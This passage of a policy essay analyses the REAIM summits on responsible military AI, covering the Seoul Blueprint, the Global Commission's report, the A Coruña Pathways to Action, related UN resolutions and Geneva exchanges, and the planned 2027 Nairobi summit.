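Two passages in the Blueprint that were not in the Call may explain why China endorsed only the Call, though both explanations are guesses. In point 19, endorsers acknowledge a list of other initiatives, including the US Political Declaration but not Xi's Global Initiative, which Mao brought up when asked about the summit. In point 6, they support "robust control and security measures" to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring dangerous military AI. Chinese diplomats may have seen this as an endorsement of export controls, although in the same point they also defend equitable access to civilian AI.

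The other absentees probably had various reasons. Nuclear weapons could have concerned India and Israel, but Pakistan, which also has them, endorsed the text. Some governments may have needed more time, as the two later endorsements suggest. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, described the Blueprint to Reuters as an "incremental step" and warned that many countries would not take part if the process moved too fast.

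### No money and no institution

Harjani mainly criticised the Blueprint for containing no guidance on implementation and for having no resources committed to it. This is hard to dispute, since endorsers promised to cooperate on capacity-building but did not name a sum, a date or an organisation to do the work. The Political Declaration at least had working groups by then, each led by governments.

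Harjani proposed similar groups for REAIM, with South Korea and each of the four co-hosts leading one. Endorsers could pay for the Global Commission to support the groups. The regional consultations could also become permanent, since governments might prefer to finance regional work over a global body in which they had less influence. Persi Paoli's warning about speed justifies modest obligations better than it justifies the lack of funding, because a few willing governments could have paid for training without asking anything of the others.

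### The Global Commission

The Dutch foreign ministry had launched the Global Commission, or GC REAIM, in The Hague in 2023 to connect the many groups working on military AI. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, or HCSS, ran its secretariat. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the Commission. Its 17 other members included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the engineer Missy Cummings, the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Persi Paoli and Jessica Dorsey, who had criticised the Call to Action in 2023, were among the 31 outside experts who advised the Commission.

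The Commission met in Washington, Seoul, Stellenbosch, Abu Dhabi and finally The Hague in June 2025, according to HCSS. It said in its *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* to the UN secretary-general that it had also contributed to the Blueprint. The chair and commissioners took sole responsibility for their report. However, ministries from South Korea, its four co-hosts and Spain, the next host, all commented during the drafting, so the recommendations are unlikely to have surprised those governments.

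The Commission published *Responsible by Design* on 24 September 2025. The title means that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start, instead of checking for it when the system is finished. The report has three guiding principles. Military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles. Its design, development and testing must follow a structured process that leaves humans with ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions. Institutions must give the people involved the training and support they need to make informed choices.

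The Commission then made five core recommendations:

1. Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law, with enough detail to identify unlawful uses.
2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility from a system's conception to its retirement, supported by training and rigorous testing.
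4. Establish a permanent dialogue between states, armed forces, industry and civil society.
5. Create a centrally coordinated network of experts to help countries build knowledge and skills.

The Commission's nuclear recommendation leaves states a weaker option, because they could pursue it through "either national policy declarations or an international agreement". A policy declaration is not normally binding, and a later government can change it. Like the Lima statement, the recommendation covers only the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, so it is narrower than point 5 of the Blueprint. A number of commissioners and experts had wanted more, and in the submission to the UN they called the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications a red line.

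Even the narrow version would be hard to negotiate. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a non-binding UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. The opponents included the United States, France and the United Kingdom, which had all endorsed the Blueprint's nuclear clause.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed the report at an event in New York in October 2025. According to *Responsible by Design* (2025), an account by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), she said the report's red lines included a ban on AI autonomously selecting and engaging targets. The report's five core recommendations do not include such a ban.

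The fourth and fifth recommendations address much of what Harjani had found missing. The Commission suggested building the dialogue around a yearly REAIM meeting, though the dialogue could later move to an existing secretariat or the UN. Working groups would cover subjects such as autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. The expert network could keep a record of AI incidents and organise reviews in which states assess one another's progress. These ideas are practical, but the recommendations do not specify who would pay for them.

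In its more detailed guidance, the Commission called on states to publish their military AI strategies and testing standards, a step that neither summit document had included. It also proposed a binding agreement to prevent military AI incidents, inspired by the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It hoped the third summit would turn the Blueprint into a "Plan for Action".

The Commission closed when it published the report, leaving governments to decide what to do with its advice. They took up only part of it in A Coruña. Harjani and Liu (2026) point out in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* that the outcome document left out the nuclear agreement, the permanent dialogue and the expert network.

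## A Coruña, February 2026: the Pathways to Action without the United States or China, and the move to the UN

The organisers had planned the third REAIM summit for the second half of 2025, but it took place on 4 and 5 February 2026 in A Coruña, in north-western Spain. Harjani and Liu call the delay inadvertent, without explaining it, and think governments lost some momentum in the meantime. More than 1,500 people registered, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' closing statement, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026). About 2,000 had attended in The Hague.

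### Who endorsed the Pathways

On the closing day, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the outcome document, the Pathways to Action (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Harjani and Liu counted 40 endorsers on 26 February, and the official list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had 45 by July. Support had clearly fallen since the Blueprint, which had 61 endorsers on its first day. The totals for the Call to Action (58) and the Blueprint (63) are not quite comparable with the Pathways count, because governments had longer to join those texts.

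Well over half of the 45 endorsing states are European. The others include Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Kenya and Chile. The nuclear-armed states that endorsed the text are France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan. The United States and China did not endorse it, and Harjani and Liu point out that each of the two earlier documents had the support of at least one of them.

### Why most states held back

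Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Harjani and Liu mention fears that the United States might annex Greenland, as well as disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. A government that relies on American protection might well avoid a text that the United States had declined. This could explain why Poland and the three Baltic states are not on the July list. But Finland, Norway and Ukraine also want American support against Russia, and all three endorsed the Pathways.

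The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Waldersee that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", a problem from game theory in which two rivals would both be better off if both held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the other does. Brekelmans said governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. This explains the lack of binding limits on military AI well, but it is a weaker explanation for refusing to endorse the Pathways, because a government would have given up very little military advantage by endorsing them.

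Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, gave the simpler explanation that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. The Pathways are more specific than the Blueprint, and a government that endorses a list of practical steps can expect questions at home about whether it has taken them.

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have explained its decision publicly. The best clue to the American position is that two months earlier, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI because it feared a "global governance" regime. The content of the Pathways is a less likely obstacle, since much of it, including testing for defined uses, auditable documentation and legal reviews, resembles what the United States had promised in the Political Declaration. China's preference for UN talks had not stopped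 it from endorsing the Call to Action.

### From principles to instructions

REAIM's third outcome document has 28 paragraphs. The first seven are introductory, and the seventh ends by inviting "all stakeholders, as applicable" to take the steps in the other 21. These steps are all invitations, although many begin with firm verbs such as "ensure", "conduct" and "maintain". No endorser promises to take any of them by a particular date or to report on the results.

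In paragraph 10, the endorsers invite states to hold both governments and individuals accountable for their decisions, including "omissions". Including omissions matters because harm from AI may follow from a failure to act, such as not withdrawing a system after it has begun to misidentify vehicles.

Paragraph 11 is about assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system is reliable and secure. The endorsers warn that AI may improve faster than the methods for checking it. They mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and "even" superintelligence, which would far surpass them. The problem could arise without either, because engineers test a system for the failures they can think of, and a more capable successor may fail in ways they did not consider. The endorsers recommend more work on assurance but do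 not suggest, for instance, that armed forces delay a system until adequate tests exist.

Under paragraph 12, decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that US forces used one such system, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during airstrikes between February and April 2026. An officer who approves a proposed target out of habit, without examining the evidence, is not using judgement, but the record may look the same as if they had examined it.

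The endorsers say that the right degree of human involvement depends on the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, and human factors such as training and fatigue. This is more useful than the Call to Action's remark about "human limitations", because a commander can do something about tired or untrained staff. But the paragraph sets no minimum for the time or information an operator should have.

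The next nine paragraphs contain the national measures:

| Paragraph | Recommended step |
|---|---|
| 13 | Involve military personnel in development and testing; train operators and commanders, with a familiarisation phase before operational use |
| 14 | Consider legal, humanitarian and operational risk assessments before deployment, and update them |
| 15 | Promote robust testing and write it into policy, doctrine and procurement; link each system to the uses for which it has passed tests |
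| 16 | Conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare |
| 17 | Protect data from theft, poisoning and other manipulation |
| 18 | Keep audit trails and documentation, with mechanisms for reporting incidents |
| 19 | Build accountability into doctrine, rules of engagement and the design of interfaces |
| 20 | Encourage clear chains of command; consider digital forensics and reviews after operations |
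| 21 | Encourage the appointment of a national contact, such as a chief responsible AI officer |

In the Blueprint, governments had committed only to "further discussions" on testing and training, but in the Pathways to Action they describe some of the work itself. Procurement is probably the most effective place to start, since a ministry can put testing requirements in a contract and refuse to pay for a system that fails them. Audit trails would help investigators establish what the software recommended before a mistaken strike and how the operator responded.

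Other steps are weaker than they look. States need only "consider" risk assessments, and they conduct legal reviews under their own procedures, so that step does little for the many countries that have none. An outsider could easily check whether a government has appointed a responsible AI officer, but not whether the officer has the power to stop a project.

### Confidence-building between governments

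Paragraph 23 describes confidence-building measures, which the Blueprint had encouraged without describing. Governments could share their policies and their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments. They could hold joint seminars and table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis, and visit each other's facilities. They could also consider crisis-communication arrangements. For example, if an AI-controlled drone crossed a border by mistake, its owner could call the other side before anyone retaliated.

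The measures are all voluntary, and the more sensitive ones include an exception for national security. The larger problem, as with the Political Declaration, is that few pairs of adversaries have both endorsed the text, though Greece and Turkey have. Pakistan has endorsed it but India has not, nor have the United States, China or Russia.

Paragraph 24 extends the cooperation to developing countries through regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts. As in Seoul, the governments did not say who would pay for these.

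### What the governments left out

The Blueprint's clause on human control in nuclear decisions has no equivalent in the Pathways. Harjani and Liu find this unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. As evidence, they cite the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state voted for. According to the United Nations, the vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

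That vote is weaker evidence than it seems. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, which is much broader than control over the decision to use a weapon. The three nuclear-armed endorsers of the Pathways had also all accepted the Blueprint's clause in 2024 and would presumably have accepted it again. Spain and its partners may have removed the clause to attract other states, but there is no public evidence of that, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the Pathways.

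The Pathways also omit the terms "human control" and "use of force", though this has attracted less attention. The Blueprint had mentioned measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The Pathways refer to autonomous weapons only when noting the CCW talks. The Spanish government's closing statement went further than the document that governments endorsed, emphasising that people must keep control at all times, especially over the use of force.

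The Global Commission wanted a permanent dialogue and expert network. Harjani and Liu attribute their absence to the cost of running new international bodies. The regional hubs and contact directories in paragraph 24 are a cheaper substitute, but they lack the central coordination that the Commission wanted.

### Industry as partner and as subject

Paragraphs 25 to 28 are about companies, academics and civil society. The endorsers support joint research on making AI more robust and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. They want governments to tell their national industries about the three REAIM texts, and invite companies to work on the design of user interfaces. In the last paragraph they call on future hosts to strengthen links with industry so that the two can translate principles into practical guidance together.

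Working closely with companies risks regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules meant to restrain it. A supplier of targeting software, for example, would benefit from guidance that its existing product already satisfies. At the summit, UNIDIR (2026) and the UN human rights office launched a voluntary framework for responsible conduct by companies in this field. Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation collaborated on it. Before the launch, the two UN bodies met privately with company representatives under a rule that protects speakers' anonymity.

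None of this proves that companies captured the process. The human rights office contributed to the framework, and governments can hardly write sensible testing rules without the engineers who build the systems. But outsiders cannot tell what companies asked for in a private meeting.

Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, would start with the duties of companies instead. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, they argue that states should regulate the suppliers of military AI, including through human rights conditions in public contracts. They also cite the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies are responsible for identifying and preventing harm throughout their business relationships. The Pathways mention human rights law, but none of the four paragraphs on industry and other outside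 groups includes such a duty.

### The resolutions and the Geneva exchanges

While preparing the later summits, the Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where they sponsored resolution 79/239. The resolution, adopted in 2024, asked the secretary-general to collect the views of states and others on military AI and write a report. The United States voted for it. The report was published in June 2025 and was the first by a secretary-general on the subject, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook.

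The follow-up, resolution 80/58, dates from 1 December 2025. It provided for a three-day meeting in Geneva to discuss the report and possible next steps, followed by a "written factual summary", according to UNODA. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States now voted against, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported.

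The sponsors proposed only three days of informal discussion. Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, describes the negotiations in *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Someone suggested a series of webinars, but few were enthusiastic, and the sponsors settled on the vague word "exchanges". Some delegations wanted assurances that the talks would not prejudge their national positions. In the final days, several others tried to persuade the major powers that the proposal was modest, but Russia and the United States still voted against it.

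The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare reports that the United States did not attend. In 13 sessions, participants discussed military AI from development to use, and its effects on nuclear, cyber, biological and chemical risks. Many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and could lead to civilian deaths or unintended escalation. Their proposals included a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill.

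Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure, and the participants agreed only that further talks would be useful. According to Joris and colleagues, the programme set aside a single hour for existing and new proposals for rules. Most of the large technology companies in the sector did not take an active part. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments use the following months to prepare options for the General Assembly's autumn session.

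### One forum or several

The Geneva meeting strengthened the argument for bringing these discussions together at the UN. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, see the exchanges as the possible beginning of a single, universal forum for military AI and related issues, but say that the fragmented existing initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers will make it difficult to create. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said in A Coruña that REAIM was at an "inflection point" and that future efforts needed coherence as the UN processes grew. Small foreign ministries in particular cannot send specialists to every meeting.

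The UN also has a wider membership than REAIM. Russia took part in Geneva, but REAIM's organisers had not invited it to The Hague or Seoul. The General Assembly, unlike the CCW, votes by majority, so the opposition of two great powers could not stop resolution 80/58.

In paragraphs 2 and 5 of the Pathways, REAIM's endorsers present the summits as an "agile" platform where governments, engineers, soldiers and academics can develop and test ideas that other initiatives may later use. The Geneva exchanges were also open to industry and civil society, so the mix of participants is less distinctive than the endorsers claim. But companies did discuss military AI in A Coruña, which most big companies avoided doing in Geneva.

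Ong argues for meetings outside the UN because UN discussions treat military AI as a disarmament problem and so aim to restrict it, which puts off armed forces that want to adopt it quickly. Ong thinks major defence conferences could achieve more through practical cooperation on matters such as testing. The argument also supports REAIM, since defence ministries help run its summits. Its weakness is that cooperation among like-minded ministries would leave out the rivals whose systems worry them most.

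Harjani and Liu reject the idea that the UN process drew states away from REAIM, because the same two governments sponsored both and meant them to be complementary. But whatever the sponsors intended, a government could have voted for talks in Geneva and decided that it no longer needed to endorse anything in A Coruña. The difference between 167 votes and 45 endorsements does not prove that this happened, because agreeing to a meeting is much easier than endorsing a list of national reforms.

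### Autumn 2026 and the next summit

In October 2026, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN was launching an initiative on military AI in response to fears that the technology threatens humanity. That autumn, 163 states supported a separate General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In November, the CCW's review conference agreed to work on regulations for such weapons by 2028 (AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)), but left open whether they would be binding.

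The United States and China were meanwhile dealing with each other directly. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached an understanding on military AI. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the next day that it required human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI, but then applied the requirement only to launching a "major military operation". The first version would cover the choice of a single target, while the second could allow software to choose targets once a person had approved the operation.

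*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. If Bessent's account is accurate, both governments accept at least part of the principle in paragraph 12 of the Pathways, though neither endorsed the document. That would suggest they objected more to the forum or to the other recommendations than to human involvement.

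REAIM will also continue. After A Coruña, Harjani and Liu doubted whether there would be a fourth summit and argued that any such meeting should focus on implementation instead of another document. In June, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced in Geneva that his country would host the summit (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*). It will take place in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026).

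Kenya co-hosted the Seoul summit and hosted REAIM's African consultations in 2024 and 2025. In October 2026 its UN mission held an event on military AI in New York with South Korea and the Netherlands. *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, from Kenya's Ministry of Defence, described the event as a precursor to the summit. Thigo wants the Nairobi meeting to focus on putting principles into practice and to bring African perspectives into the discussion. Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal were the only African states on the July list of endorsers.
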